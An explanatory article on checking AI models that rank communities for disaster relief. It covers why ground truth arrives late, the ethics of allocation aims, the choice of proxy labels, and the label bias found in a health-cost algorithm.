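# How to check AI models that rank communities for disaster aid when the facts arrive late

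## How relief is ranked and why the facts arrive late

When a storm approaches or an earthquake has just struck, relief agencies have to decide which districts and villages get cash, tents and clean water first, because there is not enough money for all of them. Increasingly, a statistical or AI model helps rank them. It combines forecasts, satellite images, census data and records of past disasters to estimate how badly each community will suffer or has already suffered. Such a model is hard to check mainly because agencies act on the ranking within days, while field teams need weeks or months to establish who was worst off.

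Agencies rank communities because they don't have enough aid for everyone who needs it. For 2027 the UN counts 234 million people in need of emergency help and plans to reach 148 million of them, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN appeals for $37 bln for humanitarian aid in 2027* (2026). It is asking donors for $37 billion, or about $250 per person reached. These totals cover wars and epidemics as well as floods and storms. A growing share of the aid goes to people with the most severe needs, according to allAfrica's *Humanitarians Seek $37 Billion for Aid Operations in 2027* (2026), which makes it more important to pick the right places.

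### The decision and who makes it

In the simplest case, staff have a fixed budget and a score for each community. They sort the communities by score and fund them from the top of the list until the money runs out. The order matters more than the exact scores, and it matters most near the cut-off. Swapping the last funded village with the first unfunded one moves aid from one to the other, whereas swapping the top two changes nothing if both get aid.

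The budget for disaster aid often exists before the disaster. In June 2026, the UN's humanitarian coordination office (OCHA, 2026) listed the money it had arranged for drought: $8 million for 200,000 people in Chad ($40 each), $2.5 million for 100,000 in Mauritania ($25 each), and $2.5 million for 20,000 in El Salvador ($125 each). Someone still has to choose which places in each country receive the money.

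That somebody is often a national Red Cross or Red Crescent society. The societies apply to an emergency fund run by their federation, the IFRC. In 2025 the fund allocated 77.4 million Swiss francs to 83 societies for 170 operations (IFRC, 2026). More than half of those operations dealt with crises in the fund's smallest category, which seldom draw a large international appeal or much press coverage.

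OCHA also manages the Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF). Part of it pays for anticipatory action, which is aid that agencies release on a forecast, before the hazard strikes or its effects peak. Jaime, Tozier de la Poterie and colleagues (2026) recount in *The long road to acting ahead* that the practice developed because warnings so often failed to prompt timely help, and that it still struggles in places with little data. Each CERF scheme has a trigger (a threshold agreed in advance that releases funds when a forecast crosses it), a list of actions and a reserved sum. By November 2025, the fund had committed $124.7 million to 25 schemes covering an estimated 5.6 million people in 20 countries (CERF, 2025). OCHA does a kind of ranking before any storm forms, because it selects countries for these schemes based partly on whether a workable forecasting model is feasible there.

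UN agencies such as the World Food Programme (WFP) and UNICEF then spend much of this money, together with local partners. Governments take part throughout. Guatemala's national weather institute supplies the forecasts and historical data for the country's drought trigger. According to OCHA's *Mozambique* (2026), a government-led working group helped design the cyclone scheme there.

### What AI supplies today

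Most of the AI now in use informs the ranking but doesn't produce it. Geo News' *Humanitarians look to put the AI in aid* (2026) describes two tools from Disha, a UN initiative that works with Google and McKinsey. One analyses anonymised mobile phone data to detect where people are fleeing. The other compares satellite images from before and after a disaster to find damaged buildings. Disha's product lead, Andreas Kortis, said the tools are meant to help aid workers avoid "going to the wrong place" while people elsewhere need them. WFP uses models to target assistance and to find duplicates in distribution lists. Its article *Does artificial intelligence hold the key to ending hunger* credits AI with cutting damage assessment from weeks to hours.

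RAPIDA, a tool of the UN Development Programme (UNDP), comes closer to ranking communities. It merges satellite imagery, AI and information from the ground into an early picture of damage and need within 72 hours, as Qehaja explains in *Better crisis data, faster recovery*. After two cyclones hit Madagascar in February 2026, UNDP combined storm data with social and economic data to identify areas where people already lived in poor conditions with few services, so that the government could direct scarce recovery money there. This goes beyond mapping damage because it involves judging who will suffer most from the same amount of damage.

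### When the facts arrive

Forecasts arrive first, and how early they arrive depends on the hazard. Guatemala's drought trigger was activated on 24 July 2025 for a rainy season starting in September. Cyclone forecasts give only days of warning, which can be too few. The Philippine scheme needs 72 hours before landfall to get aid moving, but the forecast for Typhoon Man-yi in November 2024 did not cross the threshold in time, according to the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *How OCHA's anticipatory approach to predictable shocks is speeding up post-disaster response*.

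After a disaster strikes, local staff, officials and residents send in scattered reports. Agencies aim to combine these into a joint picture within 72 hours of onset and a rapid assessment report within two weeks. Those deadlines go back to *The Multi-Cluster/Sector Initial Rapid Assessment (MIRA)* (2014), a manual from the IASC, the main forum of UN and other aid organisations. UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, still uses the 72-hour deadline.

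Satellite maps appear in the same few days. The EU's Copernicus emergency service delivers its rapid maps in 24 to 48 hours on average and five days at most, according to *CEMS On-Demand Mapping* (Ceccato and Rosales Sanchez, 2025). Part of the wait comes from satellite overpass times, limits on what operators can task a satellite to photograph, and access to ground stations (Losco, Di Ciollo and colleagues, 2026, *Timely wildfires characterization through EO data in response to emergencies*). Even so, this step has sped up the most. Damage figures used to arrive weeks late, according to Global Issues' *Using Better Data to Break the Cycle of Permanent Crisis* (2026), but imagery now identifies damaged buildings within days. Ground checks still come afterwards. In Venezuela in 2026, engineers' inspections refined the first AI-assisted estimates.

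Food Security Cluster's *The Five Phases Of The Assessment Framework* places slower, in-depth assessments in weeks three and four, with more from week five onwards. The fullest count is the post-disaster needs assessment, a government-led tally of damage, losses and recovery needs that also draws on what affected people report. Guidance differs on when to start it. PreventionWeb's *Post-Disaster Needs Assessments (PDNA)* recommends starting in the first weeks, so that the results can inform the revision of the UN's emergency appeal at five to six weeks. World Bank guidance recommends starting the damage and loss count only once the relief stage is over and the hazard has abated, and allows two to four weeks for it, including the field survey. According to PreventionWeb's *PDNA guidance*, data collection after the Haitian earthquake of 14 August 2021 ran from 30 August to 22 September, which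 was day 16 to day 39. Analysis and writing took additional time.

Many disasters never get such a count. Governments and their partners had completed 55 post-disaster needs assessments by mid-2017, according to ReliefWeb's *Post-Disaster Needs Assessment PDNA* (2018), a review of about a decade of practice. By comparison, the Red Cross fund alone supported 170 operations in 2025. Anyone who plans to check a ranking against the official needs assessment may find that none is ever written.

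Death tolls can take the longest to establish. After Hurricane Maria struck in September 2017, Puerto Rico's government put the death toll at 64. It raised the figure to 2,975 in August 2018, after a George Washington University study estimated the excess deaths.

Aid money can move before a disaster strikes, as it did for Hurricane Melissa in October 2025. CERF released $4 million for Haiti on 21 October and $4 million for Cuba on 24 October. The Cuban release came within four minutes of the forecast crossing the threshold and five days before landfall there. Jamaica had no CERF scheme. OCHA's analysts flagged on 23 October that the storm would be historic for the island, but CERF released its $4 million after landfall on 28 October, in response to the devastation. The Jamaica Red Cross did get 80,000 francs before the storm from the IFRC's fund, which can approve and transfer such grants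 within 24 hours, but most of its roughly one million francs came once the impact was evident.

Ordinary response grants are slower. In 2025 the IFRC approved them an average of 10.6 days after the event that justified them, and 4.9 days after the national society's request. On average, approval still came before the two-week assessment report was due, and well before any household survey.

| Time from impact | Facts in hand | Money committed |
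|---|---|---|
| Months to days before | Seasonal or storm forecast | Pre-agreed CERF sums, Red Cross early-action grants |
| Days 1 to 5 | First reports, joint picture at 72 hours, satellite damage maps | Fast-tracked emergency grants |
| Days 6 to 14 | Rapid assessment report, at the end of this period | Most ordinary Red Cross response grants |
| Weeks 3 to 6 | Field inspections, household surveys, early needs-assessment results | Revised emergency appeal |
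| Months later | Full needs assessment, final death toll | Reconstruction funds |

Funders want to shift more money to the top row. Worldwide, agencies acted on forecasts 146 times in 2025 and released almost $120 million, according to Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory action reached 9.6 million people in 2025* (2026). In November 2026, UN agencies launched a platform meant to secure more than $3 billion in risk financing by 2030. OCHA's financing director, Lisa Doughten, called current funding for early action "slow and fragmented", according to allAfrica's *New Platform Aims to Get Money Moving Before Disaster Strikes* (2026). Money released early can prevent harm instead of only repairing it afterwards, but the shift also means that agencies will commit a larger part of the budget when they have only a forecast.

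### A flood in ten villages

Suppose a river floods ten villages and an agency can afford to help four. The agency's welfare target is to avert as much suffering as it can. Nobody can measure suffering directly, so the agency's analysts use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the target. Their proxy is the share of houses destroyed. They train a model to predict this share, using past figures from the district's damage register as labels. Two months after the flood, inspectors count the destroyed houses in all ten villages. Their count is the ground truth, the best later measurement of what happened.

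| Village | Model's prediction | Register (label) | Inspectors (ground truth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 65% | 65% |
| B | 60% | 55% | 55% |
| C | 50% | 45% | 45% |
| D | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| E | 20% | 35% | 35% |
| F | 15% | 0% | 80% |
| G | 10% | 0% | 70% |
| H, I, J | under 10% | 0% | under 5% |

The model flags its top four villages, A, B, C and D, so those get the aid. Suppose a village counts as hit if it lost at least 30% of its houses. According to the register, the flood hit A, B, C and E. Precision is the share of flagged villages that were hit, which is three of four, or 75%. Recall is the share of hit villages that the model flagged, which is also three of four, or 75%.

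The inspectors find that the flood hit six villages, including F and G. It had cut the road to those two, so the official who files the returns never got through, and a clerk entered the blanks as zeros. Precision stays at 75%, but recall drops to three of six, or 50%. With money for only four villages, no ranking could have achieved recall above 67%. If the inspectors had visited only the four funded villages, they would have measured precision correctly but never learned about F and G.

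### Three questions that sound like one

Saying that a model works can mean that it predicts its label. Analysts can test this without fieldwork by running the model on past floods and comparing its output with the register. This is the easiest check, and accuracy figures usually come from it.

It can also mean that the label tracks the welfare target. Testing against the register can't settle that, because the register itself is in doubt. It may be wrong about the houses, as in F and G, or right about the houses and still misleading. Suppose the families in A have savings and relatives in town, while those in E are day labourers who lost their tools and grain. A tent or a cash grant may then avert more suffering in E, even though A lost nearly twice the share of its houses.

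The question may also be whether aid sent according to the ranking does good. Answering it means comparing what happened with what would have happened if the aid had gone elsewhere or had not come. allAfrica's *UN Launches Insurance Safety Net to Help Protect Families Before Disasters Strike* (2026) describes how Salma, a woman in Bangladesh, received WFP cash 24 hours before the 2024 floods. She bought food and firewood and raised her bed and livestock pens above the water. Her account is decent evidence that early cash helped one household, but it doesn't show whether her community should have ranked above another, where the same cash might have done as much or more.

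A good answer to one of these questions does not guarantee a good answer to the others. A poor model can send aid that does plenty of good if nearly everyone on the flood plain could use it. More worryingly, a model can be accurate on recorded data and still rank villages wrongly. If the model in the example predicted the register exactly, its precision and recall on recorded data would both be 100%. It would fund A, B, C and E, and even against the inspectors' list of hit villages it would do as well as any ranking could, with 100% precision and 67% recall. But it would send nothing to F and G, which lost a larger share of their houses than anywhere else on the river. More training data from the same register would not fix this, because those records would have the same blanks.

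## What a ranking of communities should aim at

Even if the inspectors' count of destroyed houses arrived complete and correct on the day of the disaster, the agency would still have to decide where to send aid first, because the count doesn't determine what the aid should achieve. Suppose an earthquake destroys 1,000 of the 5,000 houses in town A, 240 of 400 in village B, and 450 of 1,500 in settlement C. The agency has 240 aid kits, each enough for one household that lost its home. Staff estimate that if a kit averts 1 unit of suffering in A, it averts 1.5 units in B, where the shops have closed, and 2 units in C, where families had no savings before the earthquake.

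| Place | Houses lost | Share lost | Suffering averted per kit | Suffering averted if all 240 kits go there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town A | 1,000 | 20% | 1 | 240 |
| Village B | 240 | 60% | 1.5 | 360 |
| Settlement C | 450 | 30% | 2 | 480 |

A comes first if staff rank by houses lost, B if they rank by the share lost, and C if they rank by what a kit achieves. Every figure in the table is assumed to be exact, so a more accurate model could not settle which order is right, and someone has to choose what the ranking should aim at.

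### The aim as a formula

One way to make that choice explicit is to write it down as a sum:

maximise Σᵢ wᵢ · bᵢ(xᵢ), subject to Σᵢ cᵢ · xᵢ ≤ M

Here i runs over the communities, xᵢ is the number of kits sent to community i, bᵢ(xᵢ) is the benefit of those kits (the suffering they avert), cᵢ is the cost of delivering one kit there, and M is the budget. The weight wᵢ is a moral judgment about how much a unit of suffering averted in community i counts compared with a unit averted elsewhere. If every kit does the same amount of good within each community, the best solution is to supply communities in descending order of w × b ÷ c, where b is now the benefit per kit. With equal weights and equal delivery costs, all 240 kits go to C.

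In practice, each additional kit sent to a community does less good, because the first ones go to the families in the worst state. Suppose the first 100 kits in C avert 2 units each and later ones only 1.2. After the first 100, kits do more good in B, so the best plan sends 100 to C and 140 to B. That averts 410 units, against 368 if all 240 went to C. So besides a ranking, the agency needs to know when to stop sending kits to the top-ranked community and move to the next.

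In the formula, the count of lost houses caps the number of kits a place can use, but it doesn't show where the next kit should go. The cap matters a great deal when there are 1,500 kits and hardly at all when there are 240. To put A first, the agency would have to weight a unit of suffering there more than twice as heavily as a unit in C. A's larger number of ruined houses doesn't justify that, since a kit reaches one family wherever it goes.

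### Averting the most suffering

The simplest aim is to set all the weights equal and maximize the total. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, sort eight rules for sharing out organs, vaccines and hospital beds. They think saving the most lives hardly needs a defence, because each life is valuable, and they list disaster triage among its uses. Medics at a mass-casualty scene pass over people who will die regardless and people who can safely wait, because an hour of treatment achieves more for those in between. Persad and colleagues also list disaster triage under a different rule, saving the most years of life, which can favour one 20-year-old over three 70-year-olds.

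A relief agency has a similar choice about what to include in the benefit term, b. If b counts only deaths averted, water purification and evacuation will score highest. If it counts all suffering averted, tents, cash and seed matter too, and a community where few people are dying can still rank high.

*Should the Numbers Count?* (Taurek, 1977) presents the best-known argument against adding up losses across people. Six people will die without a drug. One needs the whole supply, and each of the other five needs a fifth of it. Taurek would flip a coin to give everyone a 50% chance, and would do the same if there were fifty people on one side and one on the other. He imagines the lone patient asking "Worse for whom?" when told that five deaths are worse than one. His reason is that each of the five would lose a life, but no one would experience a loss five times as great as the lone patient's.

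Taurek then considers a case close to disaster relief. A volcano threatens an island with many people at the north end and a handful in the south, and there is only one coast guard ship. Taurek grants that the captain may have a duty to sail north, but he bases that duty on an agreement. The ship belongs to all the islanders, and if none of them knew where they would be when the volcano erupted, all of them could accept a policy of saving the larger number, because it gives each person the best chance of being rescued. The argument does not work for people who already know that they live in the south. Residents of a small village on a flood plain are in the same position. If the rule is to serve the biggest places first, they can see in advance that their village will lose out in every flood.

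Taurek's critics mostly attack the step from what a victim may do to what a bystander should do. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, reduces the argument to two premises: a man may save his own arm rather than a stranger's life, and what the rest of us ought to do must match what he ought to do. Parfit asks whether some difference between the man and us could undo the second premise. An obvious candidate is that he would lose the arm and we would not. An aid agency is always a bystander, so any permission people have to favour themselves does not allow it to ignore the number of people at stake. Sanders (1988), in *Why the numbers should sometimes count*, holds that numbers always matter and sometimes decide the case. Cohen (2014), in *Don't Count on Taurek*, argues that ignoring them leads to inconsistent choices.

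For relief work, the critics are more convincing, though one part of Taurek's case still holds. Lawlor, in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, accepts that numbers count but still allows a coin toss between a group of 1,000,000 and a group of 1,000,001, because the value of giving everyone a chance may outweigh one extra life. Many communities near a funding cut-off differ by about as little. The dispute doesn't arise in the example of A, B and C, because every option helps 240 households and only the good done per household differs.

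### Priority to the worst off

Many people reject equal weights because they send aid to a comfortable family over a destitute one whenever the comfortable family would gain even slightly more. Parfit's lecture *Equality or Priority?* starts from Thomas Nagel's case of a parent who can give a larger benefit to one child or a smaller benefit to another child who is worse off. For utilitarians, only the size of the benefit matters. Nagel answers that helping the worse-off child is more urgent, even though the benefit is smaller (quoted in Parfit 1997, a shorter version of the lecture). On the priority view that Parfit develops, a benefit matters more the worse off the recipient is.

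This view changes the weight w and leaves the benefit b alone. People often confuse the two. A hundred dollars does more for a poor family than for a rich one, but that difference is already part of b, so a ranking with equal weights accounts for it. *On giving priority to the worse off* (Parfit, 1991) makes the further claim that benefit itself has diminishing moral importance, so that even an equal gain in welfare counts for more when it goes to someone worse off. An agency that holds this view should estimate b first and then apply the weight. If its estimate of 1.5 for B already includes an informal bonus for poverty, adding a poverty weight counts poverty twice.

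Giving priority to the worst off also means choosing how much extra weight to give them. Suppose the families in B are worse off than those in C. B overtakes C only if its weight is more than a third higher, because 1.5 × 1.33 is about 2. If C's weight is 1, the kits still go to C when B's weight is 1.2, but they go to B when it is 1.5. Staff who agree that the worst off should come first can therefore still disagree about the ranking.

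An agency that acts before a storm has to consider risk, which McCarthy points out early discussions of the priority view mostly left aside. McCarthy defends the principle behind the view but argues that the view itself fails. Suppose families in one village will lose 4 units of welfare for certain, families in another face an even chance of losing 8 or nothing, and a kit averts a quarter of whatever loss occurs. The expected loss and the expected benefit are the same in both. The villages tie if the ranking weights benefits by expected loss, but the second comes first if it weights them by how badly off people end up, because aid there only helps families who suffer the larger loss.

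Who counts as worst off also depends on when need is judged. Persad and colleagues support priority for the worst off but reject "sickest first" as a way to apply it. A patient with a slowly failing liver may look healthier today than an acutely ill one but may be worse off later, when no donor liver is available. Likewise, a district whose crops are failing shows less distress this week than a flooded one but may be in a worse state by spring.

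### Fair shares and fair chances

Aid agencies usually speak of need. Under the principle of impartiality that the Red Cross and Red Crescent movement adopted in 1965, need alone should guide relief, the most urgent cases come first, and nationality, race, religion, class and politics make no difference. The principle rules out favouritism, but it gives less help with A, B and C, because "need" can mean how many people have lost something, how badly off they are, or how much aid would help them. Persad and colleagues likewise object to treating "medical need" as a plain clinical fact, arguing that no medical criteria for allocation are value-free.

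On one reading of need, each place should get aid in proportion to its losses. The three places lost 1,690 houses, so 240 kits cover 14% of the affected households, with 142 kits going to A, 34 to B and 64 to C. This averts about 321 units of suffering, a third less than sending everything to C. Its appeal is that everyone's claim counts for something. Under the ranking by benefit per kit, 1,000 homeless families in A get no kits because of an estimate that might be wrong.

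The philosopher John Broome gives the best-known defence of this idea. He argues that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength, where a claim is a reason for helping someone that is owed to that person. When a good can't be divided, he considers a lottery weighted by the strength of the claims the next best option. But as lines quoted in Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly* show, this kind of fairness can be perfectly satisfied even when people with equal claims get very little or nothing. An agency that left all its kits in the warehouse would be fair in this sense. Fairness therefore has to be combined with some other aim, such as doing good.

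If w is the number of households in need and b is the logarithm of the kits sent, maximising the sum divides the kits in proportion to need. Under a logarithm, each further kit adds less benefit in a place that already has many. An agency that divides aid this way is therefore acting as if the benefit of each further kit falls quickly, and it can check whether that is true.

Equal chances are harder to fit in, because a lottery replaces maximising with a draw. Broome (1984), in *Selecting people randomly*, argues that a utilitarian approach can't adequately explain when fairness calls for a lottery. Persad and colleagues list the practical attractions: lotteries are quick, resist corruption, need little information about the recipients, and stop small differences from having drastic effects. But a draw ignores everything else, including large differences in what aid would achieve, so Persad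 and colleagues would use it as one part of a larger system. Jølstad and Gustavsson (2023), in *Against tiebreaking arguments in priority setting*, would put every factor that matters into the main criteria and then settle ties by lot. This is sensible for a relief agency, because a factor used only to break ties has no effect on most decisions but completely determines a few. An agency can also allocate aid by lottery while its model is unproven.

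Persad and colleagues reject first come, first served, which can look like a lottery, because it favours people who are well informed, well connected and quick to travel. An agency that funds whichever district reports its damage first makes the same mistake with communities.

| Aim | What changes in the formula | Where the 240 kits go | Suffering averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most suffering averted | Equal weights | C | 480 |
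| Most lives saved | Equal weights, b counts only deaths averted | Depends on death risk | Not known |
| Priority to the worst off | Higher w for worse-off people | B, if its weight is over a third above C's | 360 |
| Proportion to losses | w is households in need, b is logarithmic | 142 to A, 34 to B, 64 to C | 321 |
| Equal chances for households | A draw replaces maximising | Same split, on average | 321, on average |

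### When the unit is a community

Most of these arguments were first made about individual patients. A community may have forty people or forty thousand, so treating communities equally means treating the people in them unequally. In a draw among all 1,690 affected households, each has a 14% chance of a kit. If the agency instead picks one of the three communities at random and sends it every kit, a household's chance is 33% in B, 18% in C and 8% in A.

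Averages can also rank families with the same loss differently. If a family in A and a family in B each lose their house, a ranking by share lost puts the family in B far ahead because of what happened to its neighbours. Sometimes the neighbours' losses do matter. Where three houses in five are down, few people have a spare room to offer, and the clinic and the shop may have gone too. That is a good reason to estimate a higher benefit for B, or to treat its families as worse off. But the share itself is a poor aim, because the poorest quarter of a large town can be in the same state as B and barely move the town's average.

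A boat to a cut-off village costs about the same with ten kits on board as with two hundred, so the cost per kit depends on how many the agency sends. An agency that works down a list one community at a time can therefore miss the best plan. Supplying two mid-ranked villages on the same road may be a better use of the money than supplying the village at the top of the list.

A community is almost never beyond help, so ranking communities has no close counterpart to the hardest category in medical triage, the patient who will die whatever anyone does. When a kit does little good in a community, the cause is usually a blocked road, an empty market or the wrong contents, and the agency may be able to fix any of these. Staff should find out why b is low before they move a community down the list.

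### How the UN narrowed its appeals

The UN recently had to make this choice on a very large scale. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026), a paper on modelling moral judgement in aid, cites figures showing that official aid from the main donor countries fell by 23.1% in real terms in 2025, and the humanitarian part of it by 35.8%. The UN's 2025 appeals received $12 billion of the $47.4 billion requested. In June 2025, OCHA cut the appeal to a core of 114 million people and $29 billion, starting with the places rated extreme or catastrophic on its severity scale.

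From the start, the 2026 appeal was limited to some of the people in need. It was for $33 billion to reach 135 million of the 239 million people counted as in need, including $23 billion for a "hyper-prioritised" core of 87 million. OCHA attributed the fall in the number of people in need to "more focused analysis, rather than a reduction in suffering".

Helping the core group costs about $264 per person, while helping the 48 million people outside it would cost $10 billion, or about $208 each. If the UN had wanted to reach as many people as possible with $23 billion, it would have started with the cheaper group and reached roughly 97 million. It chose the core group instead because those people were worst off. The appeal totals don't show whether this choice also averted the most suffering, because that depends on how much good the money does in each group.

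Drawing the line this way raises serious objections. Severity ratings describe areas, so the core includes a better-off family in an extreme district but leaves out a destitute one in a moderately affected district. Without help, people just below the line can also cross it, and they then cost more to assist. A defender can answer that when only a quarter of the requested money is available, any line would exclude people with strong claims, and that this one at least protects those closest to death.

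### Weights from people's choices

If the weights are a moral matter, an agency might not want to leave them to whoever writes the code. It could instead infer them from people's choices. Suppose respondents must choose between a kit that averts 2 units of suffering for a family with savings and one that averts 1 unit for a family with none. If they split evenly, they are treating a unit for the poorer family as worth about twice as much. The agency can then estimate a set of weights from many such choices with different numbers. The Moral Machine experiment, which asked people whom a self-driving car should spare, gathered 40 million decisions in this way from 233 countries and territories.

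Nowak describes Allot, an instrument for aid in which participants spend about forty minutes on 27 dilemmas, in one of six languages. The budget never covers everyone. Participants can choose a recipient or skip with a reason, and sometimes they can also split the money or refuse all the options. Dilemmas reappear in different words with the same numbers, to separate the effect of wording from the effect of the trade-off. Each option has hidden scores on seven ethical criteria, whose names Nowak is withholding until 2030 so that they don't influence future participants.

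AllotNet turns these choices into weights. It multiplies an option's scores by the weights to get a utility u, and sets the probability of choosing that option to exp(u) divided by the sum of exp(u) over all the options. If one of two options has a utility 1 higher than the other, the model predicts that people will pick it about 73% of the time. Training finds the weights that make the observed choices most likely. A single set of weights would blend people who disagree and could produce a rule that none of them holds, so the model has eight sets and gives each participant a mixture of them.

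Nowak tested the model on 5.6 million sessions from simulated people, generated from eight moral types with known weights that the model was not given. The model recovered the order of the seven criteria exactly, and the groups it found matched the eight types well (83.5% purity). This is useful evidence that the estimation works, because the true weights of real people aren't available to check against.

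The test is evidence only about the software. The program generated eight types of simulated people who weigh criteria by simple addition, and the model has the same structure, with eight sets of weights. Real people may not choose that way. The test used about 98 million choices, while the real study is expected to collect several thousand comparisons per subgroup. That is too few for a model of this kind, so Nowak plans to compare it with a simpler statistical model. The only real data so far are 206 responses from 12 people who tried the instrument before launch, and Nowak excludes those responses.

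Even a model that perfectly recovered people's real weights would only show what they prefer, which may be unfair. People tend to favour their own group, and a faithful model would learn that too. AllotNet can set the terms for this favouritism to zero when it scores aid options. That seems right, but it means someone has already judged which of the public's preferences should count.

The same paper shows a problem with the benefit term. Its planner uses a version of the formula above, which measures the weighted need a plan closes per dollar, adjusted for how long the gain lasts. On 400,000 simulated households with a budget of $12 million, only 384 of the 1,000 households with the highest need scores received anything. Those passed over were mostly larger families. Their median basic monthly costs were $163, against $105 for those served. One household short of 97% of its basic costs got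 nothing, while another short of 6% got about $6 a month, because that closed its gap completely. This happens because the planner counts closing a family's gap once, whether the family has two members or eight, while the cost rises with every member.

A ranking of communities can go wrong in the same way. Suppose an agency measures benefit as the fall in a community's share of unsheltered households. Sheltering everyone in A takes 1,000 kits and lowers that share from 20% to zero, while in B 240 kits lower it from 60% to zero. Each kit shelters one family in either place, but by this measure a kit sent to B looks 12.5 times as good as one sent to A, because A has 12.5 times as many houses.

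## How an aim becomes a training label

Once an agency has settled its aim, its analysts usually turn it into a label in several steps. They first replace the benefit of aid with need, assuming that the people who are worst off gain the most from help. They then replace need with loss, because officials record losses. Finally, they pick one kind of loss, such as housing, set a cut-off for counting it, and average the result over a district or municipality.

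The Philippine Red Cross and OCHA share a typhoon model that illustrates the result of these steps. The Netherlands Red Cross's 510 initiative trained it on more than 60 past storms. Its label is the percentage of houses in a municipality that a storm completely damages, according to *Impact-based forecasting for anticipatory action to typhoons in the Philippines*, a page from the UN's disaster risk reduction office (UNDRR). One part of the model predicts whether that figure will reach 10%. Suppose two municipalities have 1,000 houses each. A storm flattens 110 houses in the first and leaves the rest untouched, while in the second it flattens 90 and tears the roofs off 600 more. Only the first municipality reaches 10%, although far more families need help in the second.

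The model works by municipality because damage records exist only at that level. A later version spreads the municipal figures over a finer grid using maps of buildings, which gives smaller units but no new observations of damage.

### Four labels and the people they miss

Suppose a flood affects four kinds of household in one town. It damages an owner's concrete house, destroys a house that three tenant families share, and sweeps away another family's makeshift shelter on the riverbank. A farm labourer keeps a dry home but has no work for three months because the fields are under water. Four common labels would record these households very differently.

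| Household | Houses destroyed | People "affected" | Money value of damage | Consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the damaged house | 0 | 5 | $12,000 | Hardly falls |
| Three tenant families | 1 | 5 | Value of the landlord's house | Falls for all three |
| Family in the shelter | 0 or 1 | 0 or 5 | Close to zero | Falls, if interviewers find them |
| Labourer's family | 0 | 0 | 0 | Falls |

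The number of houses completely destroyed is fairly easy to check, and losing a home is among the worst things a disaster does to a family. But a house with three tenant families counts the same as a house with one, and a makeshift shelter counts only if officials regard it as a house. The number also leaves out labourers who lose their work but not their homes.

The fives in the next column come from EM-DAT, a global disaster database that the Université catholique de Louvain maintains. Its definition, reproduced in ADRC's *Data Book 2020*, counts people as affected if they need immediate help with basics such as food, water and shelter during the emergency. The database's total also includes the injured and the homeless. Staff enter "thousands affected" as 2,000. If a source gives only the number of damaged houses, they multiply it by five in developing countries and by three in industrialised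 ones, as EM-DAT's *Human Impact Variables* explains. A house with fifteen tenants in a developing country would then count as five people. Many of these figures are therefore house counts multiplied by a fixed number, with the same gaps as the original counts.

The label also doesn't measure severity, since a family that needs bottled water for three days counts the same as one that has lost everything. The labourer may need no help in the first week and a great deal in the sixth. EM-DAT acknowledges that its sources have no common standard for "affected". It also leaves out events with fewer than ten deaths and fewer than 100 people affected, unless someone declares an emergency or appeals for international help. PreventionWeb's *EM-DAT and quantitative analysis* gives the hypothetical example of a village of 90 people where lightning kills nine, which would not enter the database if the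 village coped with help from nearby.

Damage measured in money suits an agency that has to budget for rebuilding, but as a measure of suffering it favours people who had more to lose. Suppose the owner in the table had $60,000 in all and lost $12,000, while ten families on the riverbank had $1,000 each and lost $800 each. The owner's loss is larger than the families' combined loss of $8,000. Economists often assume that welfare rises with the logarithm of wealth, so that losing the same percentage hurts everyone equally. On that assumption, the owner's welfare loss is −ln(0.8), or 0.22, and each family's is −ln(0.2), or 1.61, so the ten families together lose about 70 times as much welfare as the owner. Tenants also do badly under this label, because most of the recorded damage belongs to the landlord and lost wages don't count as damage.

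Household consumption, the value of what a family eats and uses, is the closest measure of welfare. It can reflect the hardship of the tenants, the labourer and the family from the shelter. But a family that sells its cow to keep eating can look unharmed that month, and a hospital bill can make a family look better off because its spending rises. An average per person hides the fact that some members get less than others. Interviewers can also miss people without a fixed address. Consumption measured before a disaster shows who was poor, but a relief agency also needs to know how far consumption fell afterwards.

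### Prediction error and label error

A ranking's error has two parts. Let M be the model's prediction for a community, L the label and T the welfare target, all on the same scale. Then

M − T = (M − L) + (L − T)

The first bracket is the prediction error and the second is the label error. A test against past records measures only the prediction error, because those records don't include T.

Random label errors do less harm than errors that follow a pattern. If clerks enter figures that are too high about as often as too low, the errors largely average out over many records. A pattern such as a steady undercount of tenants remains however many records there are, so the model learns it.

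Algama, Chandana and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps*, measure both a model's errors in predicting a poverty index and the index's mismatch with consumption poverty in Sri Lanka. They used phone records and satellite data to rank 13,985 small divisions by poverty, then compared the rankings with an index of housing and assets from the 2012 census. Their best model found 83% of the poorest quarter on that index, compared with 45% for a ranking by night-time brightness. They also checked the index against an official estimate of consumption poverty for 331 larger divisions. The two lists of the 25 poorest shared only 17 places, so even a model that predicted the index perfectly would miss eight of the 25 poorest by consumption. Their model found 86% of the 25 poorest by the index, so its list could contain about 14 to 20 of the 25 poorest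 by consumption, depending on whether its mistakes offset those of the index.

Consumption is often hard to predict. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (2025) reports models for nine African countries that explained between 12% and 50% of the variation in consumption among households not used to train them. Analysts who look only at test scores will be tempted to switch to a label that is easier to predict, which can raise the score but make the model serve the aim less well.

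### A health model trained on cost

A well-known case of label error comes from American health systems, which used commercial software to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital, with records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The aim was to find people with complex health needs, but the label was each patient's medical costs in the following year. The software did not use race as a predictor.

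The software looked fair when judged against its own label, cost. At the median risk score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically put people forward for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. The reason was that Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of conditions, probably because of barriers to care and worse treatment by the health system. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the gap in health closed, which raised the Black share of those above the threshold from 17.7% to 46.5%.

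The researchers also trained three new models in the same way on different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. All three models predicted one another's labels reasonably well, so comparing their test scores would have done little to reveal this difference. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. It worked with the researchers to replace cost with an index of cost and health, and this change alone reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

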